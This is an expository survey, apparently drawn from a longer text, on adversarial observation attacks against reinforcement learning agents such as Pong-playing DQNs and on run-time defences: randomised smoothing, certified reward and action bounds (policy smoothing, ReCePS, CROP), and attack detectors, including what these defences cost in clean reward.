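# Randomised smoothing and attack detection as run-time defences for reinforcement learning policies, and what they cost in normal operation

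## Attacks on what a trained policy sees, and defences that act at run time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Training produces a policy, a function that takes in what the agent observes and returns an action. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, control robots, drive vehicles and manage power grids. Most of these policies are neural networks, and as with the networks that classify images, a very slight but well-chosen change to the input can change the output completely.

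Two kinds of defence are meant to protect a policy after training. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the observations so that small changes to them have little effect. Detectors monitor the observations or actions and raise an alarm at signs of tampering. Both have drawbacks when nobody is attacking, because noise hides useful detail and false alarms interrupt an agent that was doing well.

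The video game Pong is a convenient example, and much of the research uses it. Two paddles knock a ball back and forth, a player scores when the opponent misses, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent controls one paddle and the computer controls the other. The state is the full situation inside the game, including the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's speed and the score. The agent receives only an observation made of pixels, not the state itself. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021), a program turns each colour frame grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and rescales the brightness to between 0 and 1. The policy takes in four frames at once, or 28,224 numbers, because a single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. It returns an action, such as moving the paddle up. The game then moves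 to a new state and gives a reward of +1 for a point won or −1 for a point lost. One full game is an episode, and the total reward for an episode ranges from −21 to 21 (the agent wins every point).

This arrangement is called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for the probability of each next state and for the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Pong played from pixels is *partially observable* because the agent sees the state only indirectly, and an attacker can exploit the gap between the state and what the agent sees.

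The research often uses two kinds of agent. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total future reward of taking each action now, called the action's Q-value, and picks the action with the highest value. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) outputs a probability distribution over actions and samples an action from it.

### The observation attack and its budgets

An observation attack changes what the agent observes but not the true state. In a game such as Pong, it alters the pixels but not the ball's actual position. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that such a change affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. If it does, the damage can grow. An agent that misses a ball loses a point, and its misplaced paddle may miss the next ball too.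 *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding as a difference from ordinary classification, where a wrong answer about one image doesn't affect the next.

A threat model specifies what the attacker can do and know. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses a typical one. The real attacker appears only after training and can change nothing but the observation. The attacker knows the true state and, in the strongest attacks, the agent's Q-values, while the agent sees only the altered observation. Some defences must also face an *informed attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

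The attacker must also keep each change small. Without that limit no defence could work, since the attacker could feed the policy a recording of some other game. Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the observation. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an attacker shifts each of the 28,224 numbers in the Pong observation by 0.01. The ℓ∞ norm of that change is 0.01, and its ℓ2 norm is 0.01 × √28,224, or 1.68. Because a change that is tiny in ℓ∞ can be fairly large in ℓ2, a guarantee in ℓ2 may give little protection against an attacker whose limit is in ℓ∞.

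The per-step budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to a single observation. It renews at every step. The episode budget, B, covers the whole game. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define it by treating all the changes in an episode as one long list of numbers and limiting the ℓ2 norm of the list:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B

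where δₜ is the change at step t and ‖δₜ‖ its ℓ2 norm. An attacker who spreads B evenly over 100 steps has only B/10 for each, but nothing forces an even spread. In Pong, as Kumar and colleagues note, the agent's moves matter far more when the ball is close to the paddle than when it is travelling away, so a sensible attacker saves the budget for those moments. The two budgets describe attackers of very different strength. Someone who spends 1.68 at every step of a thousand-step game has used an episode budget of about 53.

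### Gradient attacks

Most attacks in this literature assume access to the policy's network and use its gradient, which gives, for each input number, the direction in which a small change would most disturb the output. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Its inventors designed it for image classifiers, where every training image comes with a correct label. A Pong frame has no such label. According to *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing policies, Huang and colleagues got round this in 2017 by assuming that the policy is already optimal, so that its own preferred action can stand in for the label. The attacker then computes how the loss L, a measure of disagreement with that action, varies with each number in the observation o, and moves every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

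altered o = o + ε · sign(∇ₒL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with several smaller ones. It recomputes the gradient at each step and, if the result falls outside the budget, projects it back inside. Ten steps of size ε/10 is a common setting.

Attacks on what a policy sees can make it fail completely. Tekgul and Marchal trained a DQN agent that won its Pong games 21 to 0. When attacked using FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary image, it lost all ten games 21 to 0. Random noise within the same limit did no significant damage, so the harm depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size. This also gives smoothing a chance of working, because smoothing adds random noise and needs a network that tolerates it.

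Those results date from 2021, and later measurements suggest that Pong is close to the worst case. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence on two tasks with much smaller observations, and averaged the reward over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05. Under FGSM, an undefended DQN kept 79% of its clean reward on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using eight numbers, and 97% on a motorway driving task. One plausible reason is that an attacker can alter only eight numbers in LunarLander and 25 in the driving task, compared with 28,224 in Pong.

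The choice of attack also matters. Another LunarLander agent, trained with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm, would have looked robust if tested only with FGSM, under which it kept 97% of its clean reward, but it kept only 59% under PGD.

### Randomised smoothing for a classifier

A proof is attractive because testing against known attacks can never rule out a better attack. Most smoothing of policies relies on a proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which is about image classification. The method can be applied to any classifier f. To classify an image, it makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the copies through f, and returns the most common class. This procedure defines a new, smoothed classifier.

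Suppose that f gives the most common class on noisy copies with probability at least pA, and any other class with probability at most pB. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every altered image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here R is the certified radius, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the distribution lies below that value. With pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

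The reason is easiest to follow with two classes. When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so f cannot give very different answers on them. For a given pA, the worst possible f has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the share of votes for the original class falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the worked example, a shift of 0.64 brings this to Φ(1.28 − 1.28), which is one half, a tied vote. Any shorter shift leaves the majority intact. Since such a classifier could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone. The proof does not depend on how f works, so it applies to networks of any size.

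However, pA is not known exactly and has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on pA, accepting a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius was wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this took 110 seconds per image on 2019 hardware. Returning an answer without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close to call. An agent in the middle of a Pong rally can't abstain as a classifier can, so a designer who borrows the method must decide what the agent should do when the vote is close.

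Doubling σ doubles R only if pA stays the same. More noise hides more of the image, so f makes more mistakes and pA drops. In the 2019 experiments, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. The larger σ did allow larger certified radii. The classifier was right with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of images at σ = 0.25, and with a radius of at least 3 on 12% at σ = 1. The ball in a Pong frame covers very few pixels, so strong noise can easily hide the object the agent most needs to find.

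Policies show the same kind of loss. When Mohan and colleagues added a single draw of weak noise (σ = 0.01) to each observation, with no majority vote, the LunarLander DQN's reward under FGSM fell from 79% of the clean level to 73%. The noise did practically no harm to the SAC driving agent.

Training on noisy images can recover some of the accuracy. A network trained only on clean images can't be expected to do well on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with the same noise that they later used for smoothing. In practice, smoothing therefore often involves changes to training as well as adding noise at run time.

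The Pong attack's change of 0.01 to every number has an ℓ2 norm of 1.68, well outside the radius of 0.64. To extend the radius to 1.68 at σ = 0.5, the policy would have to choose the same action on about 99.96% of noisy copies. Even then, a radius for one observation is not a guarantee about a whole game, because the attacker can watch how the agent responds to earlier noise and adapt. The classifier proof does not cover this kind of adaptation, and Kumar and colleagues had to deal with it before they could bound the total reward.

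### How to score a detector

A detector raises an alarm when it classifies the agent as under attack, without changing the policy. It can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, and three figures describe these errors. Recall is the share of attacks that set off the alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that correspond to real attacks. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases that set off the alarm.

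A detector's precision depends on how common attacks are in the test, and tests usually contain far more attacks than ordinary use would. Suppose an attacker interferes with 100 of 1,000 games, and the detector raises the alarm in 90 of those and in 18 of the 900 clean games. Its recall is 90%, its precision is 90 out of 108, or 83%, and its false-alarm rate is 2%. If the attacker interferes with only 10 games in 1,000, the same detector catches 9 of them and raises about 20 false alarms, so its precision falls to roughly 31%. Tekgul and Marchal report precision and recall for their own detector, AD3, and the precision score is hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of the test games were attacked. The false-alarm rate does not depend on that proportion, so it is the better guide to how a detector affects normal operation.

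It also matters whether the false-alarm rate is per game or per step. A rate of 2% per game means a false alarm in one game in fifty, while 2% per step means about twenty in a thousand-step game. How much reward the agent loses to each false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Some systems replace the suspect observation, some stop the episode, and some skip the observation. Schott and colleagues remark that skipping suits only settings where the agent need not act on every observation.

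### Where these defences fit, and what to report about them

A run-time defence acts on the inputs or outputs of a policy that is already in use. Mohan and colleagues designed their software around defences that act on inputs, so each observation passes through the attack and then the defence before it reaches the policy. A training-time defence changes the policy itself, most often by attacking it during training so that it learns to withstand attacks. This is the main alternative to the defences described here.

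Surveys classify smoothing differently. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort defences into five groups: adversarial training, competitive training (against a learning opponent), robust learning, adversarial detection, and defensive distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the first. Only detection works mainly at run time, and randomised smoothing has no group of its own. Schott and colleagues place smoothing among general-purpose methods, with distillation and changes to network architecture, and group detection with adversarial training. Wu and colleagues also conclude that no defence works against every attack and that the field lacks a common standard of evaluation, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

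A fair account of any of these defences needs at least two numbers, and a third where one exists. The first is clean reward, the total the agent earns with the defence on and no attack. In Mohan and colleagues' experiments, the attacks had no measurable effect on the SAC driving agent, but a detector that replaced suspicious observations with the last one it accepted cut the agent's reward to between 15% and 17% of the clean level.

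The second number is reward under attack, which means little unless the attack and its budget are stated. The third is the certificate, a proved bound that holds against every attack within a stated budget, usually with a stated statistical confidence. It may be a certified radius for one action or a certified reward for a whole episode. Detectors generally offer no such bound. A certificate should be reported with the clean reward, because a Pong policy that moves its paddle up whatever it observes has an infinite certified radius but would lose nearly every point.

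## Policy Smoothing: a guarantee on the total reward

Kumar and colleagues adapted randomised smoothing to agents in 2021 and called the result policy smoothing. It adds independent Gaussian noise n, with standard deviation σ, to every number in an observation o before passing it to the original policy π. The smoothed policy therefore takes the action π(o + n).

Unlike a smoothed classifier, a smoothed policy acts on a single noisy copy of each observation, so it has no votes to tie and runs almost as fast as the original. The repeated sampling happens before deployment, when the designer runs thousands of complete episodes with the noise on and no attacker, records the total reward of each, and calculates how low the average reward could fall under attack.

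Earlier certificates for reinforcement learning worked step by step, for example by proving that the agent's action would stay the same at each observation. If that holds at every step, the total reward stays the same, but if it fails at even one, the total has no useful bound. Yet a Pong agent can easily make a few wrong moves while the ball is travelling away without losing the point. Policy smoothing lets individual actions change and bounds only the total reward.

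### Why the classifier proof fails for an agent

The classifier proof does not carry over directly to a whole episode treated as one long image with noise on every number. The proof works only if the attacked cloud of noisy inputs has the same round shape as the clean one. Classifiers meet this condition because the attacker chooses a change before the program draws the noise.

Someone attacking an agent makes many changes and can watch the agent between them. The agent's actions depend on the noise, so they reveal something about it. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an episode of two steps. At the first step, the attacked observation is the clean one plus a shift plus noise, so its distribution is still a shifted copy of the clean one. Suppose the attacker can tell from the agent's action whether the noise was positive or negative, and then pushes the second observation up if it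 was positive and down if it was negative. On a graph with the first observation on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the clean observations form a round cloud. The attack moves the right half of the cloud up and the left half down, so the result is no longer a shifted copy of the clean cloud and the classifier's formula does not apply.

This freedom helps the attacker. If early noise has left a Pong paddle out of position, for instance, the attacker can see that and use the budget at that moment.

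### The proof

The proof applies to any yes-or-no outcome of an episode, such as "the agent wins" or "the total reward is at least 15". Let p be the probability of that outcome when the smoothed policy plays without an attacker. The aim is to find how far an attacker with an episode budget of B can lower p. The proof does not depend on how the game or the policy works, so the game does not have to be Markov.

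Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. If the attacker chooses randomly among several changes at some step of an episode, the agent's average chance of success is no lower than its chance under the most damaging change. The attacker therefore does at least as well by always making that change. The same argument applies at every step, so a deterministic attacker, whose every change is determined by what has happened so far, can do at least as well as any random one.

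The next part uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. Every possible episode has one probability density when nobody attacks and another under a particular attack. Among all sets of episodes that have probability p without the attack, the lemma identifies the one with the lowest probability under the attack. This set contains the episodes that the attack makes rarest relative to normal play, with just enough of them for their total probability without the attack to reach p. The worst possible game for the agent would count exactly these episodes as successes. The set can have a very complicated shape when the attacker adapts, whereas for an image classifier it has a flat boundary and is easy to work with.

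The *adaptive* Neyman-Pearson lemma, the main theoretical result of the paper, gets round this by working backwards from the end of the episode:

1. Let the attacker spend all of the remaining budget at the last step. This can only do more damage in the worst case.
2. Take the last two steps at which the attacker changes anything, and hold fixed everything that happened before them. From that point on, the noise still to come is an ordinary round Gaussian cloud, and the two remaining changes together shift it by a known distance. By Pythagoras, that distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the remaining budget.
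3. A round cloud looks the same from every direction, so only the length of the shift matters. The attacker can do equal damage by spending the whole remaining budget at the earlier of the two steps, on a single number.
4. The attack now has one step fewer. Repeat until the entire budget B falls on one number in the first observation.

What remains is a single shift of length B against noise of standard deviation σ, which is the classifier problem again. The theorem follows:

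probability of success under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games with the noise on and no attacker. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, the agent still wins at least Φ(0.645), or about 74%, of its games if B equals σ. The guarantee falls to Φ(−0.355), or about 36%, if B is twice σ, and to 9% if B is three times σ.

The worst-case attack in the proof would be a poor way to attack a real game. Changing one pixel in the opening frame of Pong, for example, would achieve almost nothing. The lemma means only that no attack on any game can push the probability lower than this attack pushes it in the least favourable game. Kumar and colleagues construct such a game, which lasts one step. The agent wins if the first number it sees, noise included, is no more than σΦ⁻¹(p) above its true value. Without an attacker, the agent wins with probability p. An attacker who raises that number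 by B lowers the probability to exactly the bound in the theorem. Proving a better bound therefore requires some knowledge of the particular game in addition to p, B and σ.

### From a probability to an average reward

A single round of Pong is either won or lost, so the theorem applies to it directly. Most games have many possible scores. For these, Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem to every score separately, lowering the probability of reaching each one, and then add up the results. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, write this out as a sum. Let r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₘ be the total rewards from m test episodes, none of them negative, and let pᵢ be a lower bound on the probability of earning at least rᵢ. Then

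average reward under attack ≥ r₁Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − B/σ) + Σ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − B/σ)

where the sum runs from i = 2 to m.

Suppose a game can end with 0, 100 or 200 points. A smoothed agent earns at least 100 points with probability 0.95 and all 200 with probability 0.80, so its clean reward averages 95 + 80 = 175. When B equals σ, the two probabilities fall to 0.74 and 0.44, and the certified reward is about 118. When B is twice σ, the certified reward is about 48.

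The designer has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of episodes, so they may be wrong. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality guarantees, with confidence 1 − α, that the estimates for all scores are off by at most √(ln(2/α)/(2m)), where m is the number of episodes. For 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.0136. If 97% of the test episodes earned at least 15 points, the designer must use 95.6% as the probability of reaching that score.

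This margin lowers the guarantee most when the agent hardly ever fails. If an agent won all 10,000 test games, the lower bound on its winning probability would be only 0.986, and its guarantee at B = 2σ would be 58%. For one task, Cartpole, Kumar and colleagues also tried bounding the chance of surviving to each of the 200 steps separately with the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to bound a single probability. Each bound had a confidence of 99.975%, so that all 200 would hold together with 95% confidence. For a step that every test episode reached, this gives a lower bound of about 0.999 instead of 0.986. The resulting certificates were slightly better.

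The guarantee is about an average over the randomness of the noise and of the game, so any one episode may still go badly. It also assumes that the deployed agent meets the same conditions as in the test episodes. If a robot's surroundings differ from the simulator in which the designer measured p, the certificate no longer holds.

### The experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks.

| Task | New numbers observed per step | Episode length | Total reward |
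|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balance a pole on a moving cart) | 4 | up to 200 steps | 1 for each step the pole stays up |
| One-round Pong | 7,056 pixels | about 100 steps | 1 for winning the point, 0 for losing it |
| Freeway (an Atari game about crossing a busy road) | 7,056 pixels | 250 steps | number of points |
| Mountain Car (drive a weak car out of a valley) | 2 | up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal |

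Three of the tasks used DQN agents. In Mountain Car, the action (acceleration) is continuous, and the agent used a related algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). A certificate on the total reward applies to such an agent, unlike certificates that guarantee an unchanged choice among separate actions.

Most of these agents take several recent frames as input. The attacker could alter each frame only when it first arrived, and both the alteration and the noise then stayed in the agent's memory. The two Atari games also repeated the agent's previous action at random moments. Otherwise, a policy could have memorised a winning sequence of moves and ignored its observations, which would have made it immune to any observation attack.

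As with smoothed classifiers, Kumar and colleagues also added noise during training, and they trained separately at each noise level. Wang and colleagues explain that the noise levels in training and at run time should match, because otherwise the reward at run time drops. The theorem would still hold, but p would be lower and the certificate weaker. Training on Freeway was so unstable that Kumar and colleagues trained five agents at each noise level and kept the best, so the Freeway results describe a good run rather than a typical one.

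For comparison, the Policy Smoothing paper attacks agents that have no defence. The attack is a version of PGD that saves its budget by acting only when it can push the agent into an action whose Q-value is well below that of the best action. It stops as soon as the agent's choice changes. The paper tries several thresholds for the gap in Q-value and reports the most damaging.

In one-round Pong and in Cartpole, the smoothed agent's certified reward was higher than the reward the undefended agent earned under this attack. This is a strong result because the certificate covers every attack within the budget, while the undefended agent faced only one, and a better attack could only lower its reward. Kumar and colleagues do not report the same for Freeway or Mountain Car. The Cartpole result is also partly due to a weak baseline. The undefended agent took five frames (20 numbers) as input and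 was much easier to attack than one that took a single frame of four numbers, which is enough to solve the task. At large attack budgets, the certified reward was still higher than the single-frame agent's reward.

Attacks on the smoothed agents did far less damage than the certificates allow for. Either real games are much less vulnerable than the worst case, or the attack was weak, and the experiments don't show which. The attack may have been weak because it looked for changes that would mislead the agent on average over 128 draws of noise, while the agent acts on a single draw, for which the same change may not work.

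The certificate and the clean reward are closely linked. With a budget of zero, the certified reward is simply the smoothed agent's clean reward less the statistical margin, and it falls from there as B grows. More noise makes the fall gentler but usually starts it from a lower point. Suppose an agent wins 99% of its games at σ = 1 and 90% at σ = 2:

| Episode budget B | Guaranteed wins at σ = 1 | Guaranteed wins at σ = 2 |
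|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 78% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% |
| 3 | 25% | 41% |

The stronger noise gives a better guarantee only for attack budgets above about 2.1. A designer who expects weaker attacks would lose clean reward without getting a better guarantee.

The running times that Kumar and colleagues list hint that noise lowers the reward even without an attack. From the smallest noise level to the largest, the time for a Cartpole episode fell from 0.20 to 0.13 seconds, as it would if the pole fell sooner and ended the episode early. The time for a Mountain Car episode rose from 0.67 to 0.91 seconds, as it would if the car took longer to reach the goal. This is weak evidence, because computing times vary for other reasons too. Wang and colleagues describe certified rewards as far below what the same agent earns without noise, and as dropping rapidly to zero as the budget grows. Later researchers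 measured the loss of clean reward directly and found training methods that remove much of it.

Certification takes relatively little compute for short games. Playing 10,000 rounds of Pong took a little over an hour on one 2018-era graphics card, compared with 11 hours to train the agent.

### Long episodes weaken the guarantee

An attacker who spends a per-step budget of ε, measured in ℓ2, at every step of an H-step episode needs an episode budget of

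B = ε√H

The theorem depends on B/σ, so for the same ε and σ the guarantee gets worse as the episode gets longer. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time without an attacker, and an ε of one tenth of σ, the figures are:

| Steps in the episode (H) | B/σ | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 74% |
| 400 | 2 | 36% |
| 900 | 3 | 9% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.04% |

To keep the guarantee at 74%, the designer would have to make σ five times larger for the 2,500-step game than for the 100-step game. But a longer game does not make the agent better at tolerating noise.

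Kumar and colleagues could not produce a useful certificate for a full game of Pong, which lasts at least 21 rounds, or roughly 2,000 steps. The certified reward was lower than what an undefended agent earned under attack. They attribute this to the worst-case game in the proof, where one early disturbance can ruin every later reward. In real Pong, each round is almost a fresh start, with only the ball's momentum and the paddles' positions carried over, so an attacker with just enough budget to win one point cannot spoil the other twenty. The guarantee is no stronger for Pong, because the theorem makes no assumptions about the game.

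Even in a short game, the certificates are far from covering Tekgul and Marchal's attack, which changed every pixel by 0.01 of the range from black to white. That change gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.84 for one new frame and an episode budget of 8.4 for a round of 100 steps. To guarantee a 74% win rate under this attack for an agent that otherwise wins 95% of the time, σ would also have to be 8.4. Noise eight times larger than the range from black to white would hide the picture completely. The certificates are meaningful against attackers who make a few changes at well-chosen moments, or very faint changes throughout.

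### Later certificates

Two later papers keep the smoothed policy but change how they calculate the bound. *ReCePS* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2023; presented at AAAI 2024) replaces the separate thresholds with a single optimisation problem. An attack changes how likely each possible episode is, but an attacker with a limited budget can move the distribution of episodes only a limited distance. The method measures this distance with an *f-divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches all distributions within the limit for the one with the lowest average reward. This search has infinitely many unknowns, but an equivalent problem has only two, and standard software can solve it. The procedure uses 1,000 episodes to find good values for the two unknowns and 10,000 new ones to calculate the bound with 99% confidence.

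For ℓ2 budgets, Mu and colleagues found higher certified rewards than policy smoothing in Cartpole and especially in Freeway, with the largest gains at large budgets. The advantage shrank as σ grew. They attribute the gain to using the whole distribution of rewards, which they say the thresholds discard, but the thresholds can hardly be the reason. In the one-step game that makes the theorem exact, suppose the reward falls steadily as the first number rises. An attacker who raises that number by B then lowers the probability of reaching every score threshold by exactly the amount in the theorem. With perfect knowledge of the clean rewards, the original bound on the average is therefore the best possible. A better valid bound has to come from estimating those rewards more efficiently, and the fixed margin of the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality leaves room for that.

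The method also extends to other ways of measuring an attack, such as the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. But an ℓ2 certificate already covers every attacker with an ℓ1 budget of the same size, because the ℓ2 norm of a change is never larger than its ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 certificate may even be stronger. With a budget equal to σ, the divergence that Mu and colleagues use for ℓ1 allows an attack to lower a probability by up to 0.38. A policy with a 95% chance of success would then be guaranteed only 57%, while the original theorem guarantees 74% against the same attacker.

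A newer extension covers an attacker who changes a limited number of the agent's actions instead of its observations. The defence again adds randomness, this time by making the agent take a bad action with a fixed probability during both training and use. In Cartpole, Mu and colleagues found that more of this randomness made the agent more robust. It could also reduce reward in normal operation, since the agent makes deliberate mistakes.

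The code for *ReCePS* reuses training and attack programs from policy smoothing. One of its example commands runs an attack with a budget of 102 on a Freeway agent smoothed with σ = 2.55. If the pixels run from 0 to 255, σ is only 1% of that range. The budget is 40 times σ, and at that ratio the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

An average can also hide occasional disasters. In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended the same optimisation to a score that penalises them, the exponential utility:

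U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)]

where R is the total reward and E the average over episodes. A negative β makes the score risk-averse. For small β, U is roughly the average reward plus β/2 times its variance, so unpredictable rewards count against the agent. Compare an agent that always earns 0.8 with one that earns 1 in four episodes out of five and 0 in the fifth. Both average 0.8, but with β = −0.6 the steady agent scores 0.8 and the erratic one about 0.75.

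Li and colleagues then trained agents with different values of β and compared their certificates on LunarLander (σ = 0.05), Cartpole (σ = 0.2) and a problem about when to repair a machine (σ = 0.5). Risk-averse training generally gave higher certified rewards than ordinary training, especially at large budgets, even when the certificate was for the plain average. On LunarLander, however, the certificates improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but got worse at −0.8.

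The machine problem shows why. A machine wears out gradually from 0 to 10, a repair costs 2, and waiting until it fails costs 5. The best policy is to repair once wear passes a certain level, and risk-averse training lowers that level. An agent that repairs early is more likely to make the right decision even when noise or an attacker makes the machine look healthier than it is. If the level is too low, however, the agent keeps making unnecessary repairs. On LunarLander the budgets went up to 1, or 20 times σ. At such budgets almost any probability of success falls to almost zero. The certificate therefore depends mainly on the lowest rewards the agent can get, which risk-averse training improves.

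Li and colleagues' proof has a gap that the original did not, because it assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. They cite the two earlier papers for this assumption, but Kumar and colleagues did not make it. They allowed changes at every step and proved that, for an ℓ2 budget, no attack could do more harm than the single early change. That proof also covers ℓ1 budgets, and the experiments use only these two norms. But the 2026 paper states its result for every ℓp norm from p = 1 upwards, and the assumption is unsafe above p = 2. For example, an attacker with an ℓ4 budget of 1 can change one number by 1, or 100 numbers by 0.32 each. The first attack has an ℓ2 length of 1 and the second 3.2, so spreading the changes over many steps can do much more harm than making one at the start.

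Li and colleagues call their work the first attempt to improve policies' certificates through training, but Wang and colleagues had already trained DQN agents for that purpose in January 2025.

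## CROP: a guarantee on each action

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), published in the same month as policy smoothing, starts with whether an operator can trust the agent's next action, which a bound on total reward cannot establish. It covers agents that choose actions by Q-value, such as DQN, and an attacker who may alter every observation, with a per-step budget of ε in ℓ2. One of its certificates gives the radius within which altering an observation cannot change the agent's action. The other two bound the total reward, one by adding noise to whole episodes and the other by searching through the actions an attacker could force.

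### The radius for one action

To choose an action, a CROP agent makes m copies of the observation, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and runs them all through the Q-network. It averages each action's Q-value over the copies and takes the action with the highest average.

Call the average for action a Q̃(a), and suppose that the network's Q-values always lie between Vmin and Vmax. Each average can then be rescaled to a number between 0 and 1:

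q(a) = (Q̃(a) − Vmin) / (Vmax − Vmin)

If q₁ belongs to the best action and q₂ to the runner-up, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

This is the formula for a smoothed classifier, except that rescaled averages replace vote shares, and it holds for the same reason. As with a classifier, adding noise does not always increase the radius, because it usually brings the two averages closer together.

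The agent only has estimates of the averages. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a margin of

Δ = (Vmax − Vmin) √(ln(1/α) / (2m))

with confidence 1 − α in each direction. Before calculating R, Wu and colleagues subtract Δ from the best action's average and add it to the runner-up's. If the runner-up then comes out ahead, there is no certificate for that step, but the agent takes the action anyway because it can't abstain. Strictly, the certificate applies to the exact averages. Near the edge of the radius the top two actions are almost tied, and an agent working from a fresh set of noisy copies may still pick the wrong one.

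### The assumed range of Q-values

The range of a Q-network's outputs is not known in advance, unlike that of a classifier's probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues estimate the range by playing some episodes and recording the Q-values.

The radius is very sensitive to this estimate. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, give an example with smoothed values of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1, 100 noisy copies and α = 0.05. If the range is [−10, 10], the radius is about 0.007. If it is [−3.5, 3.5], the radius is about 0.086, twelve times larger, although the agent's preference is the same. A wide range does harm twice, since it shrinks the rescaled difference between the actions and also widens the margin Δ. Extending the example to more copies separates the two effects:

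| Assumed range | Radius, 100 copies | Radius, 10,000 copies | Radius, exact averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−10, 10] | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| [−3.5, 3.5] | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.147 |

A range that is too narrow is more dangerous because it can make the certificate false. Suppose the designer assumes a range of 0 to 1, but the network outputs −100 for an action in a small region the test episodes never reached. If 0.1% of the noisy copies land there, they lower the action's average by 0.1. An attacker who shifts the observation by about 0.76σ can raise that share to 1%, which lowers the average by a further 0.9. Under the formula, a shift of that size can lower the average by at most 0.3. Sun and colleagues argue that CROP's radii may be greatly overestimated because test episodes cannot visit every state and so may miss such outputs.

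In CROP, Wu and colleagues clip every Q-value to the estimated range before averaging, so −100 becomes 0. The argument is right for a plain average but leaves out this step. Because clipped values cannot leave the range, the certificate is valid for whatever range the designer picks, as long as the deployed agent clips its values in the same way. A bad estimate reduces performance instead of invalidating the certificate. With a range of [−3.5, 3.5], true values of 5 and 4 both become 3.5, so the agent can no longer rank the two actions.

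Counting votes avoids the estimate. For their own agent, S-DQN, Sun and colleagues give 1 to the action with the highest Q-value on each noisy copy and 0 to the rest. Averaging these scores gives vote shares, which lie between 0 and 1 whatever the network outputs, so the classifier formula applies unchanged. However, vote shares don't reflect how much better or worse one action is than another. An action that is slightly better on 60% of the copies and disastrous on the other 40% wins the vote, even though its average Q-value would be lower.

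Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches using 100 copies per decision. Two of the three smoothed agents that averaged Q-values had a radius of zero in all three games, and the third had 0.062 in Pong, 0.067 in Freeway and zero in RoadRunner. The S-DQN agents had radii between 0.050 and 0.113. With so few copies, averaging gives no certificate unless the Q-values of the top two actions differ by more than 24% of the assumed range. S-DQN had also been trained to cope with the noise, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the votes.

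### A bound from whole episodes

CROP's second certificate uses the same smoothed policy and the same kind of noisy test episodes as policy smoothing, but calculates the bound differently.

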